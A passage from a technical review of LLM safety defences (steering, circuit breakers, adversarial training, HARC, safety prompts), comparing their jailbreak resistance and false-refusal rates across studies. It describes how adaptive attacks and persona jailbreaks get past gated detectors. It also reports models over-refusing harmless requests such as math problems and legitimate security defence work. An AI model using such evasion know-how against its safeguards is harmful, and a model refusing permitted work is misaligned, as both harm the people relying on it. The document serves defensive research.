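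A larger comparison, *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, June 2026), tested fixed steering, CAST, AlphaSteer and probe-gated steering, in which a small trained classifier switches the vector on, against five types of attack on seven models. In November, Mitra added a note that errors in the evaluation code leave the empirical results unsupported, so the paper's attack success and false-positive rates are not evidence for or against any of the methods. The design was also weak for ranking the methods. Four attack types had 40 prompts each and the fifth had 20, so even a method that stopped all 40 attacks of one type could have a true failure rate of up to about 9%. The study scored most answers by keyword matching and steered every model at layer 14, regardless of the model's depth.

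The paper's theoretical argument doesn't depend on those experiments. Any gate that compares an activation at one layer with a harmless reference will miss an attack whose activation falls inside that reference. Checking again at every new token doesn't help while the activation stays there. This is close to true by definition and generalizes the two-number example. The argument doesn't show how often ordinary jailbreaks land in that region, or how easily an attacker who knows about the gate could aim for it. Weng and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker could do this to FineSteer.

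## What happens when a refusal representation is trained into the weights?

Representation-level training fine-tunes the model to shift its own activations on harmful requests. Like steering, it aims for a certain pattern of activations, but the trained model needs no steering at run time and runs at its normal speed. The training still relies heavily on signals the model already has, so it may do little for harmful requests that the model doesn't recognise.

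### Moving harmful activations away

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained models so that harmful text no longer produces the activations it used to. Their loss compares the trained model's activation, h′, with the activation h that a frozen copy of the original model produces from the same text:

loss = a · max(0, cos(h, h′)) on harmful text + b · ‖h − h′‖ on text to preserve

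The first term reaches zero once the new activation is perpendicular to the old one. If the old activation is (3, 4), for example, a new one at (4, −3) gives zero loss, and the max stops training from pushing it any further. The second term keeps the activations for ordinary conversations and for refusals the model already makes close to their original values. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with the two terms weighted equally.

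A model that refuses well rarely produces harmful activations to train on. Zou and colleagues therefore deleted the harmful request from many examples and kept only the harmful answer. The loss then applies to the model's activations while it writes harmful text, whatever the prompt. Average attack success across ten test conditions fell from 38.1% to 3.8% in Llama-3-8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% in Mistral 7B. In one of those conditions, the attacker directly controlled the model's input vectors. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, later reached 100% success with a stronger version of that attack, so at least that part of the result was too optimistic.

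This loss does not train the model to refuse. A model with circuit breakers often breaks off into nonsense, which counts as safe but gives the user no explanation. A harmless request that triggers the mechanism by mistake can get nonsense too. Zou and colleagues left moving harmful activations onto a refusal direction to future work.

They also tested whether the change needs to be in the weights. They trained a small classifier to check the activations at every token of the answer, and replaced the answer with a refusal if the classifier detected harm. On Llama-3-8B, the classifier and circuit breakers each refused 6.2% of ordinary requests. Over five test conditions, the classifier cut attack success from 32.6% to 6.8%, and circuit breakers cut it to 3.1%. The classifier had the easier test, because no attack was designed to fool it. Even so, much of the benefit seems to come from acting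 on the answer as the model writes it, which a classifier can also do without changing the weights.

Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) took the idea of a difference vector directly from steering. Their method, RepBend, which they describe in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, runs the same text through the original and the trained model and subtracts the activations. With s for that difference on safe text and u for the difference on unsafe text,

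loss = ½‖s‖ − α‖u‖ − β · (similarity among activations on unsafe prompts) + γ · KL

The first two terms keep safe activations in place and push unsafe ones away. The third makes activations on different unsafe prompts more alike, so that the model responds to all of them in a similar, refusal-like way. The last is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence on safe text, which measures how far the trained model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's. Chua and colleagues describe RepBend as bending activations along learned safety directions, but the loss rewards moving unsafe activations away from their original values in any direction.

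RepBend reduced average attack success over eight tests from 34.0% to 3.1% in Llama-3-8B, while compliance on XSTest fell only from 85% to 84%. Yousefpour and colleagues warn that the method can be sensitive to the values of α, β and γ. One reason may be that the second term has no lower bound, so the model can always reduce its loss by moving unsafe activations further, whereas the circuit-breaker loss stops at zero. When Chua and colleagues applied RepBend to other models using their own implementation, those models refused nearly all harmless prompts.

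### Making refusal survive interference

Another group of methods keeps an ordinary loss on the output text but disturbs the activations during training. In latent adversarial training, an automatic search looks for the disturbance that would do the most damage. The version in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, by Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), repeats two steps:

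1. Find a vector δ, no longer than a set limit ε, that makes a known harmful answer as probable as possible when added to the activations.
2. Adjust the weights so that the model refuses even with δ added.

The researchers disturbed four evenly spaced layers, and only at the prompt's tokens. They also trained on ordinary conversations, or added a KL penalty, to preserve normal behaviour. In Llama-3-8B, one automated attack succeeded 14.3% of the time after plain refusal training and 3.3% after the adversarial version. The score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 63.9% to 61.3%, and training took nine times as much computation. The adversarial version also disturbed the input vectors in a similar way, so this comparison doesn't show how much disturbing the deeper layers contributed.

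*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) reports that, as a side effect of this training, two components captured about 75% of the variance in the activation differences, more than in the comparison models. The trained model held up better when researchers removed refusal vectors taken from any of the models, but removing its own vector damaged it more than removing the comparison models' vectors damaged them.

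Refusal-feature adversarial training, or ReFAT, imitates attacks instead of searching for them. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) found that four kinds of successful attack all shifted activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction, and that restoring the activation along this direction stopped most of them. (They measured at the last token of the user's turn, so their direction may include some of the harmfulness signal.) If attacks mostly suppress one direction, a trainer can imitate them by removing it. On a random share of harmful training prompts, ReFAT removes the refusal direction and trains the model to refuse anyway, which forces it to use other information. ReFAT recomputes the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, and removes it only during training.

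When the refusal direction was removed at test time, attacks on Llama-3-8B succeeded 53.3% of the time before training, 50.8% after ordinary refusal training and 10.4% after ReFAT. The ReFAT model still answered about 97% of safe XSTest questions. ReFAT needed one backward pass per training step, compared with 11 for latent adversarial training. It still failed on some attacks that led the model to respond in another language or very colloquial English. Yu and colleagues link these failures to the narrow set of instructions used to compute the direction.

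Later work disagrees about how to handle the refusal direction during training. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed it at randomly chosen layers and tokens, and also trained the model to return to a refusal after a harmful opening. Computing the direction once worked much better than recomputing it during training. When they removed the refusal direction from the finished Llama-3-8B models, the one trained with a fixed direction complied with 0.2% of harmful requests and the one trained with recomputed directions complied with 75.8%. The recomputed directions were unstable and often no longer controlled refusal. Removing the direction more often also increased over-refusal, from 20.0% with no removal to 28.5% at a removal probability of one half and 49.5% when they removed it everywhere.

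In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026), who could not reliably reproduce ReFAT's results, tried to build several refusal mechanisms into a model. They found a direction that controls refusal, removed it, and retrained the model to refuse without it. They did this ten times, keeping all the earlier directions removed. Removing all ten from the finished Llama-3-8B raised compliance with harmful requests only from 0% to 1%. In a variant that removed only the latest direction in each training round, compliance rose to 97%. Training can therefore make refusal much less dependent on a few directions, although the last five directions were barely active on any prompt. Coalson and Hong suspect the later rounds taught the model to refuse in ways that no single direction describes.

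### Training harmfulness and refusal together

HARC, short for harmfulness-and-refusal coupling, tries to repair the gap between recognising harm and refusing. Chua and colleagues start from the harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and the refusal direction at the template token that follows. For each training prompt, they measure p(harm) and p(refusal), the cosine between the activation at each token and its direction. The loss at the prompt is

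harmful prompt: max(0, m − p(harm)) + max(0, m − p(refusal))

harmless prompt: max(0, p(harm)) + max(0, p(refusal))

Each of these hinge terms becomes zero once its condition holds. The margin m is 0.5, so both signals should be at least 0.5 on harmful prompts and at most 0 on harmless ones.

| p(harm) | p(refusal) | Loss if the prompt is harmful | Loss if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 + 0.4 = 0.4 | 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 |
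| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0 |

The first row, if harmful, is a request that the model recognises but is not about to refuse, and the whole loss comes from the missing refusal signal. A second pair of hinges does the same for the answer, using the two directions for a model that is already answering. The full loss is

total = prompt hinges + answer hinges + 10 · KL + refusal text

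The KL term keeps the model's answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's, and has the largest weight because fine-tuning easily damages ordinary behaviour. The last term is the usual supervised loss on refusals to harmful requests, so HARC, unlike circuit breakers, trains the model to write a refusal.

Training changes only small matrices added alongside the original weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, these matrices amount to about 1% of the parameters. The hinges apply at two layers for the first 1,000 steps and at four after that. HARC uses layers where the harmfulness and refusal directions differ from each other but each stays similar from prompt to answer. In Llama these were layers 25 to 28.

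As the weights change, the original directions stop matching the model's activations. Every 200 steps, HARC therefore computes fresh directions and blends them with the old ones:

new direction = 0.7 · old + 0.3 · fresh, rescaled to length 1

The blending prevents one odd estimate from redirecting the training. The directions stay fixed between updates, so the model can lower the loss only by changing its activations.

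Despite the name, no term links the two signals directly. A harmful prompt with p(refusal) = 0.1 gets the same push toward refusal whether p(harm) is 0.6 or 0. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the coupling arises indirectly, over many steps and updates. The two signals do seem to become coupled, since their directions became much more similar in the trained layers and later layers. Persona and rewording jailbreaks, which had activated only one signal at the prompt in Llama, activated both after training.

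Removing parts of the loss shows what each contributes. Below, harmfulness is a model judge's rating of answers to three kinds of jailbreak, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and over-refusal is measured on XSTest.

| Training loss | Llama-3.1-8B: harmfulness | Llama-3.1-8B: over-refusal | Qwen-2.5-7B: harmfulness | Qwen-2.5-7B: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.49 | 10.9% | 0.63 | 9.1% |
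| Refusal text only | 0.18 | 23.9% | 0.31 | 33.9% |
| Refusal text and KL | 0.23 | 6.5% | 0.40 | 9.6% |
| With prompt hinges added | 0.12 | 3.9% | 0.15 | 5.7% |
| With answer hinges added instead | 0.11 | 7.8% | 0.22 | 10.4% |
| Full HARC | 0.12 | 3.5% | 0.17 | 2.6% |

The KL term removed most of the extra over-refusal but made the defence a little weaker. Adding either pair of hinges then cut harmfulness roughly in half, and using both pairs mainly reduced over-refusal. Chua and colleagues also say that using both helps the model resist jailbreaks that suppress both signals, but their figures don't support this. On requests disguised as code, where lower scores are better, Llama scored 0.22 with the answer hinges, 0.27 with the prompt hinges and 0.29 with both.

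### Harm that the model doesn't recognise

After HARC, code-disguised requests still produced activations like those of harmless ones, in both models and at both positions. Llama's harmfulness score on them fell only from 0.35 to 0.29. Chua and colleagues explain that the loss can only amplify a signal that already exists, because its gradient, the push it gives the activations, shrinks with the activation's component along the direction. That doesn't follow from their formula. For a direction v of length 1, the gradient of the cosine has length

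√(1 − cos²) / ‖h‖

which is largest when the cosine is zero. The last row of the hinge table describes such a request, and if it appeared in training with a harmful label, it would get a full push on both signals.

A likelier explanation is that the training didn't cover these requests. The harmful training data contained none of the code-disguised test prompts, so the model has to generalize to them from other requests. As in the simplified picture of safety training, the push depends on how closely an input matches a learned pattern. A persona prompt that still shows the harmfulness signal matches well, while a disguised request hardly matches at all. The KL term and the harmless hinges also hold harmless-looking activations in place, including those of disguised requests.

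The two explanations suggest different remedies. Chua and colleagues propose including disguised requests when computing the directions. This helps if the model represents the disguised harm somewhere in its activations. If its activations are the same as for harmless requests, including the disguised requests only dilutes the harmfulness direction. In that case, adding labelled examples to the training data could teach the model a distinction it doesn't yet make.

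In Xie and colleagues' results, the limit varies between models. Their training cut attack success on code-disguised requests from 87.1% to 0.2% in Llama-3-8B, but only from 86.5% to 73.5% in Mistral 7B. Llama-3-8B may have had usable information about the disguised harm that the refusal direction did not capture. It may also have learned to refuse anything in that format. Testing it on harmless requests disguised in the same way would show whether it did.

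HARC is better suited to models that still represent harmfulness but refuse less often than before. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), some models complied with most harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data, yet a detector built for the original model still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly at the last token of the request.

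## Which method refuses most harm for the fewest false refusals?

No method is best on every model. Fine-tuning that also preserves ordinary behaviour has the best record so far, though much of the evidence comes from researchers testing their own methods. A safety prompt helped an older Llama model only a little but helped newer models that reason before they answer a lot. Steering results vary the most, partly because they depend on who set it up.

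### Fine-tuning and gated steering on two models

Chua and colleagues compared HARC, which trains the harmfulness and refusal signals together, with five other defences. A model judge scored answers to four kinds of jailbreak from 0 (harmless) to 1, and the table shows the average as the jailbreak score. They measured over-refusal on XSTest. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: jailbreak score | Llama-3.1-8B: over-refusal | Qwen-2.5-7B: jailbreak score | Qwen-2.5-7B: over-refusal |
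|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.430 | 10.9% | 0.632 | 9.1% |
| Supervised training | 0.157 | 23.9% | 0.257 | 33.9% |
| DPO | 0.067 | 48.8% | 0.324 | 16.5% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.120 | 11.3% | 0.509 | 5.7% |
| RepBend | 0.078 | 87.8% | 0.019 | 100% |
| CAST (gated steering) | 0.355 | 28.3% | 0.589 | 12.6% |
| HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% | 0.133 | 2.6% |
| HARC with DPO | 0.015 | 10.0% | 0.260 | 5.7% |

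HARC had the lowest over-refusal and a low jailbreak score on both Llama and Qwen. DPO did slightly better against jailbreaks on Llama, but the model then refused nearly half of the safe questions. RepBend had the best jailbreak score on Qwen, but the model refused every safe question.

The other methods rank differently on Llama and Qwen. Circuit breakers came close to HARC's jailbreak score on Llama without adding false refusals, but most of the jailbreaks that had worked on Qwen still worked. DPO resisted jailbreaks better than supervised training on Llama but worse on Qwen. Adding DPO to HARC almost eliminated harmful answers on Llama but made Qwen worse, nearly doubling HARC's score. On requests disguised as code, supervised training made both models worse, raising Llama's score from 0.350 to 0.455 and Qwen's from 0.417 to 0.505.

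HARC's lead on over-refusal is also less clear on a second benchmark, CoCoNot, where the HARC version of Llama refused 8.1% of harmless requests, compared with 7.4% before training and 5.4% with circuit breakers.

Chua and colleagues call the jailbreak scores attack success rates, but averaging them gives figures they describe elsewhere as harmfulness ratings. A score of 0.430 therefore probably doesn't mean that 43% of attacks worked. The results are also limited to single runs on two models from 2024, although three runs of HARC gave similar results.

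HARC and supervised training used the same data, but DPO learned from a separate collection of preference pairs, so its results may reflect the data as much as the method. The supervised row also understates how well supervised training can do, because adding HARC's penalty on drift from the original model (the KL term) removed most of its extra false refusals. Much of HARC's advantage in false refusals over plain supervised training therefore comes from that penalty rather than from coupling the two signals.

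### Steering results depend on who sets it up

CAST is the only steering method in the table, and it did badly. But Chua and colleagues were comparing it with their own method, and CAST needs a well-chosen layer, threshold and strength. Weng and colleagues also compared CAST with their own method on the same two models, as did Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *TERM*.

On Llama, CAST reduced harm by 17% in Chua and colleagues' tests, 41% in Dang and colleagues' and 67% in Weng and colleagues'. On Qwen, the reductions were 7%, 1% and 59%. The groups used different jailbreaks and judges, which must explain some of the variation. Those differences can't so easily explain the results on XSTest, where the questions are fixed. There, CAST raised Llama's over-refusal from 10.9% to 28.3% in one set of tests and lowered it from 7.2% to 6.0% in another.

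On newer small models, CAST looks like one of the best defences available. *Detecting What Queries Seek* (Luo, Wei and Zhao, 2026) found that it stopped between 92% and 99% of jailbreaks on Phi-4-mini, Gemma3-4B and Qwen3-8B, compared with 44% to 66% without steering. But with CAST, Gemma3-4B's score on school mathematics problems fell from 84.7% to 24.7%, while Qwen3-8B's fell only from 91.3% to 87.0%. In one example, a model with CAST refused to work out how many grams of chips would fit a calorie target, saying the question was about food that could cause harm.

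SCANS, which steers toward or away from refusal depending on the request, did poorly in the same tests. It had almost no effect on Phi-4-mini's resistance to jailbreaks. On Qwen3-8B, it reduced the share of safe XSTest questions that the model answered from 95.2% to 42.0%, although Cao and colleagues designed it to reduce over-refusal. Either SCANS transfers poorly to new models, or it needs more careful tuning than researchers with a competing method gave it.

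The CAST row therefore doesn't represent steering in general. In Dang and colleagues' tests, AdaSteer, which adjusts the strength of steering to each input, stopped 91.9% of jailbreaks on Llama and 91.7% on Qwen. With AdaSteer, Llama refused only 1.6% of safe XSTest questions and Qwen 4.8%, although Qwen also refused 13.0% of safe OKTest questions. These figures deserve some trust because the researchers tested AdaSteer as a rival to their own method and had no reason to favor it.

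Their own method, TERM, did better still, stopping 97.0% of jailbreaks on Llama and 98.4% on Qwen with 1.2% over-refusal on XSTest in both. TERM has no refusal vector. It measures how widely the model spreads its attention while writing, compared with how widely it did at the end of the prompt. If the spread stays unusually high, TERM changes what one layer adds to the residual stream:

x(next layer) = x + ω · (the layer's usual update)

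ω = 1 − βC, but never below −1

Here C, which lies between 0 and 1, is a running average of the warning signal, and β sets the sensitivity. When C is near zero, the layer works as usual. As C rises, the update shrinks and can reverse. Removing the comparison with the prompt raised Llama's average over-refusal on XSTest and OKTest from 1.4% to 77.8%.

On these numbers, the best steering methods look about as good as HARC. But nobody has compared them on the same attacks with the same judge, so it isn't clear which is better.

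### A one-sentence prompt against steering

Chua and colleagues did not test a safety prompt. Borah, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Always Refuse*, compared one with steering on Llama-3.1-8B. Their method, RAS, adds one refusal vector at layer 20 during the first steps of the answer, with no gate. They computed the vector from about 3,900 safe and 3,900 unsafe prompts. (Their formula subtracts the unsafe average from the safe one, the reverse of the usual order, which is probably a slip, since adding that vector should make refusal less likely.)

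The test set was WildJailbreak, with 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones written to look like jailbreaks. The last two columns are calculated from the refusal rates.

| Defence | Attack success | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Discriminability (d′) | Refusal criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 45.1% | 5.2% | 1.50 | 0.87 |
| Safety prompt | 47.3% | 49.9% | 6.7% | 1.50 | 0.75 |
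| RAS | 31.3% | 68.6% | 7.1% | 1.95 | 0.49 |

The system prompt made the model slightly more likely to refuse but no better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, as Gupta and Tanwisuth also found across 72 prompts. Steering improved both numbers. The gain in d′ is uncertain, though, because the counts of refused harmless prompts are small, at about 11, 14 and 15 out of 210. It is also surprising, because the vector had no gate and ungated steering has usually caused many false refusals. Borah and colleagues may have steered only weakly, or the harmless prompts may have been easy to recognize as harmless. Testing the vector on XSTest would help show which explanation is right.

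Borah and colleagues compared steering with a weak prompt, "Remember to act responsibly and avoid generating harmful content". It states no policy, gives no examples and doesn't say what to do in doubtful cases. The comparison shows that steering beat this prompt on this model. A more explicit prompt would probably have produced more refusals and might have closed some of the gap.

### All three methods on the same models

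Very few studies compare a safety prompt, steering and fine-tuning. *Self-Guard* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did so on three sizes of Qwen3 (4, 8 and 14 billion parameters) with reasoning switched on. The safety prompt, Self-Reminder, tells the model to be a responsible AI and avoid harmful or misleading content. It appears before and after the user's request, so it is a little more than a system prompt. The steering method was AlphaSteer, which is meant to leave activations for harmless requests unchanged. The fine-tuned versions included STAR-1, SafeKey and SafeChain, which all use supervised training.

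These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. HarmBench consists of plain harmful requests, and MATH is a set of mathematics problems.

| Defence | HarmBench attack success | WildJailbreak attack success | XSTest F1 (higher is better) | MATH score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 40.3% | 0.831 | 92.2% |
| STAR-1 (fine-tuning) | 0.5% | 13.0% | 0.884 | 90.4% |
| SafeKey (fine-tuning) | 0.3% | 12.3% | 0.893 | 90.6% |
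| SafeChain (fine-tuning) | 53.3% | 34.4% | 0.635 | 86.2% |
| AlphaSteer (steering) | 36.3% | 44.6% | 0.845 | 65.8% |
| Self-Reminder (prompt) | 10.5% | 10.4% | 0.926 | 91.0% |
| Self-Guard (prompt and steering) | 5.0% | 8.0% | 0.920 | 90.2% |

On plain harmful requests, STAR-1 and SafeKey were clearly better than the prompt at all three model sizes. On WildJailbreak, they were slightly better than the prompt at 4 billion parameters and slightly worse at the two larger sizes. Fine-tuning with SafeChain, however, made the model answer more plain harmful requests than it did before, so the training data matter at least as much as the choice to train.

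The prompt was worded as vaguely as the one in Borah and colleagues' test, but it cut attack success on WildJailbreak by 62% to 81%, compared with 9% on Llama in their test. Repeating the instruction after the request may have helped. Qwen3 can also reason about the instruction before it answers, which Llama did not do.

AlphaSteer had little effect on harmful answers in the two smaller models and made all three much worse at mathematics. In Weng and colleagues' tests, it had stopped nearly all attacks on Qwen2.5-7B. Perhaps its sample of harmless activations didn't cover Qwen3's long chains of reasoning, so steering disrupted that reasoning.

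The F1 score doesn't measure false refusals alone. If refusing an unsafe question counts as a hit, then

F1 = 2 · hits / (2 · hits + misses + false alarms)

On XSTest, a model that refuses 160 of the 200 unsafe questions and 15 of the 250 safe ones has an F1 score of 0.853. If it instead refused 190 unsafe and 20 safe questions, its F1 would rise to 0.927, even though it refused more safe questions. The prompt's high F1 therefore shows a good overall balance between refusing unsafe questions and answering safe ones, but not necessarily fewer false refusals than the undefended model.

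Self-Guard keeps the prompt and adds a steering vector, which is the average change the prompt causes in the model's activations on about 1,000 harmful requests. Compared with the prompt alone, it cut attack success on HarmBench by more than half at every model size, while XSTest F1 fell by between 0.006 and 0.032. In one example, a user asked for a blog post promoting an essential oil as a treatment for schizophrenia. With the prompt alone, the model's reasoning included the point that it should not spread harmful information, but it still wrote the post, another case of recognising harm without refusing. With the vector added, it refused.

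None of the other comparisons in this section covers all three methods. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of all three on a model released in 2026, and the standard jailbreaks may no longer be hard enough for such a comparison. The newest model that Dang and colleagues tested, Qwen3.5-9B, stopped 94.6% of their attacks with no added defence, and TERM raised this only to 95.6%.

### Why safety training causes false refusals

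Harmful requests contain many harmless words, so a model that learns to refuse help with a fake testimonial video may also come to refuse help with an ordinary video. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call these harmless cues refusal triggers.

To find them, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request without its harmful intent and checked that GPT-4o would answer the result. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents, for example, became one about getting documents out of a filing cabinet legally. They then trained an "uncensored" Llama 3, a version that rarely refuses, with the loss

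loss = α · (loss on refusals of harmful requests) + (1 − α) · (loss on answers to harmless requests)

Before training, the model refused 3.6% of the triggers. After training with α = 1, which leaves out the harmless requests, it refused every trigger. With α = 0.2, it still refused 71.4% of the triggers, but only 45.4% after GPT-4o had paraphrased them very loosely. Refusals therefore spread most to requests that resemble the harmful training data. In a separate test on Llama 2, the model's activations were also closer to those for the triggers when it refused a harmless request than when it answered one.

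General instruction data doesn't prevent false refusals well, because few ordinary instructions resemble harmful requests. The remedy is to train the model to answer the triggers themselves. The table compares about 22,000 general instructions with 248 trigger-based ones, with results averaged over five sets of harmless requests and three sets of harmful ones.

| Model and harmless training data | Harmless requests refused | Attack success |
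|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, before safety training | 6.5% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3, general instructions | 89.6% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3, triggers | 28.5% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5, before safety training | 3.9% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5, general instructions | 67.5% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5, triggers | 28.5% | 3.2% |

With general instructions, Llama refused 95.8% of school mathematics problems, and with the triggers it refused 1.0%. Llama's d′ was roughly 1.4 with general instructions and 2.3 with triggers, so the triggers improved discrimination as well as making the model less ready to refuse. False refusals were still well above their level before training, although Xue and colleagues write that the triggers brought them below it.

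These results are extreme. Few developers would release a model that refuses most mathematics problems, and string matching may have miscounted some answers. But the account fits the results of Neuwinger and colleagues. They used much the same remedy, harmless near-copies of harmful requests, and their Llama model ended up with few false refusals.

### When defenders sound like attackers

Computer security is a hard case because defenders and attackers use the same vocabulary. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from legitimate defenders in a US student competition, where teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. These rates include vague answers that avoided useful detail, as well as outright refusals.

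The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. They refused most often on some of the most important work, rejecting 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware. Keywords alone predicted refusals little better than chance, while a numerical representation of the whole request predicted them well. This suggests that the models reacted to overall similarity to harmful requests, as the trigger account predicts, but Campbell and colleagues couldn't examine the training data to confirm it.

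The models refused 21.8% of requests that said the work was authorised and 11.6% of those that didn't. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks. But students may have mentioned authorisation mainly when their request already sounded dangerous. To check this, the researchers removed the mention from the refused requests, and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of that drop would have happened even without the change, because models often answer differently on a second try.

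All three models date from 2024, so the rates may be out of date. Even so, a deployer can't assume that a sentence in the system prompt about authorised security work will reduce false refusals, and needs to test it on the model in question.

### Which orderings recur

The most consistent result is that methods that push toward refusal without protecting harmless requests tend to produce many false refusals, whether they act on weights or activations. Adding a penalty on drift, trigger-based training data or a good gate reduces them. RAS is an exception, based on a small set of harmless prompts.

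Well-designed fine-tuning also tends to do best on plain harmful requests, but the evidence comparing all three methods comes from one family of models. There is similar evidence from prompt injection, in which an attacker uses text inside a document to try to take control of the model. *CounterSteer* (2026) proposes a steering defence but reports that SecAlign, a fine-tuned defence, did best against fixed attacks on one model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) mentions two earlier studies in which prompting and fine-tuning both outperformed steering at restoring aligned behaviour.

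Whether prompts or steering works better depends on the model and the version of each method. Steering did better than a weak prompt on Llama-3.1-8B, while a prompt did better than a badly matched steering method on Qwen3. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) reports that several steering methods made Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B less safe than without steering. The ranking of DPO, circuit breakers and supervised training also differed between Llama and Qwen, so a developer can't rely on results from another model to choose among them.

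## How well does each defence hold against hostile prompts?

The adversary here can write prompts but can't change the model, its system prompt or its detector. Some safety fine-tuned models have held up well against attacks designed for them. Gated steering can't stop attacks that its detector misses, and it is less clear how well safety system prompts would hold up. The methods fail partly for different reasons. Some attacks succeed because the defence misses the harm, while others succeed even though it detects the harm.

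### Fixed jailbreaks and adaptive attacks

A static evaluation tests a defence on a fixed set of known jailbreaks, while an adaptive evaluation uses an attack designed for that particular defence. The two can give very different results. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B with no added defence. Jailbreaks from a fixed set succeeded on 12% of harmful requests, while an attacker trained against the model succeeded on 94%.

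Part of the gap comes from the number of attempts. The fixed set had one prompt per request, but the adaptive attacker had 40 attempts and needed only one to work. Even if each attempt independently had only a 5% chance of working, at least one of the 40 would work 87% of the time.

A defence may also have learned to recognise familiar jailbreaks rather than the harmful requests they contain. According to the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), some developers may train a system to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request is harmless. Such a system can score better on jailbreak prompts than on plain harmful requests, but a new kind of jailbreak could get past it.

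Fixed sets of prompts are still good at exposing weak defences. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences that act on the model's input, used only public jailbreaks, because a defence that fails against these can't be considered robust to adaptive attacks. Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites successful attacks on Llama, Claude and GPT models as evidence that non-adaptive tests systematically overestimate robustness. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that the choice of evaluator also affects how much robustness a defence seems to add.

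### The detector is the weak point of gated steering

The gate in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* checks each prompt once with a linear detector. If the detector flags the prompt, the software adds the refusal vector throughout the answer. The main test model was Falcon-Mamba-7B, which carries information between tokens in a running internal state instead of using attention. On three types of fixed jailbreak, the gate cut attack success from 82–98% to 5–30%. Steering every prompt stopped just as many attacks, but the model then refused 86% of harmless questions, compared with 12% with the gate or without steering.

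The gate protects harmless requests, but it also gives the attacker an easier target. An attacker facing constant steering has to find a prompt that makes the model comply despite the added vector. With a gate, a prompt that the detector scores as harmless switches the steering off, so the attacker only has to beat the undefended model. Consistent with this, an attack optimised against constant steering failed, while one optimised against the detector and steering together raised attack success from 3.7% to 15.3%.

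Most attacks still failed. The attacks weakened a transformer's detector, but on Falcon-Mamba the detector flagged all 100 attacked prompts and only 1% succeeded, compared with 15% without the gate. Designing the attacks also required access to the detector, which ordinary users of a hosted model would not normally have.

Some detectors fail even without an adaptive attack. On RWKV-6, another model without attention, a well-known persona jailbreak cut the detection rate for harmful prompts from 100% to zero. On two transformers, a detector trained only on plain prompts flagged every harmless request written in a jailbreak template. Adding such requests to its training data fixed this.

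Steering added no protection beyond the detector's. Returning a fixed refusal whenever the detector fired worked equally well at stopping attacks and letting harmless requests through.

*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) examines why detectors miss jailbreaks. The detectors were trained on plain harmful and harmless prompts and read the activation at the last token. Doda then put new harmful requests into known jailbreak templates and tried a second method that used activations from the whole user message.

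| Model | Plain harmful requests flagged (last token) | Jailbreaks flagged (last token) | Safe XSTest questions flagged (last token) | Jailbreaks flagged (whole message) | Safe XSTest questions flagged (whole message) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0% | 72.2% | 23.0% | 98.1% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6% | 86.9% | 32.5% | 97.0% | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 95.0% | 63.6% | 36.0% | 97.0% | 6.0% |

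Making the last-token detector larger did not reliably help. In every missed jailbreak where Doda could locate the original request, the same detector fired on the request's tokens. This is weak evidence by itself, because the detector also fired on at least one token in every safe XSTest question.

The whole-message method gives better evidence. It fits one statistical model to activation sequences from harmful prompts and another to those from harmless prompts, then checks which fits a new message better. On Llama, it raised discriminability (d′) from about 1.3 to 3.4. Some of this gain may come from recognising jailbreak templates, because the safe questions contained no jailbreak wording. Still, the results suggest that a gate can miss harm that is visible elsewhere in the model's activations. Doda did not test the method against adaptive attacks.

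### Reducing over-refusal can weaken resistance to jailbreaks

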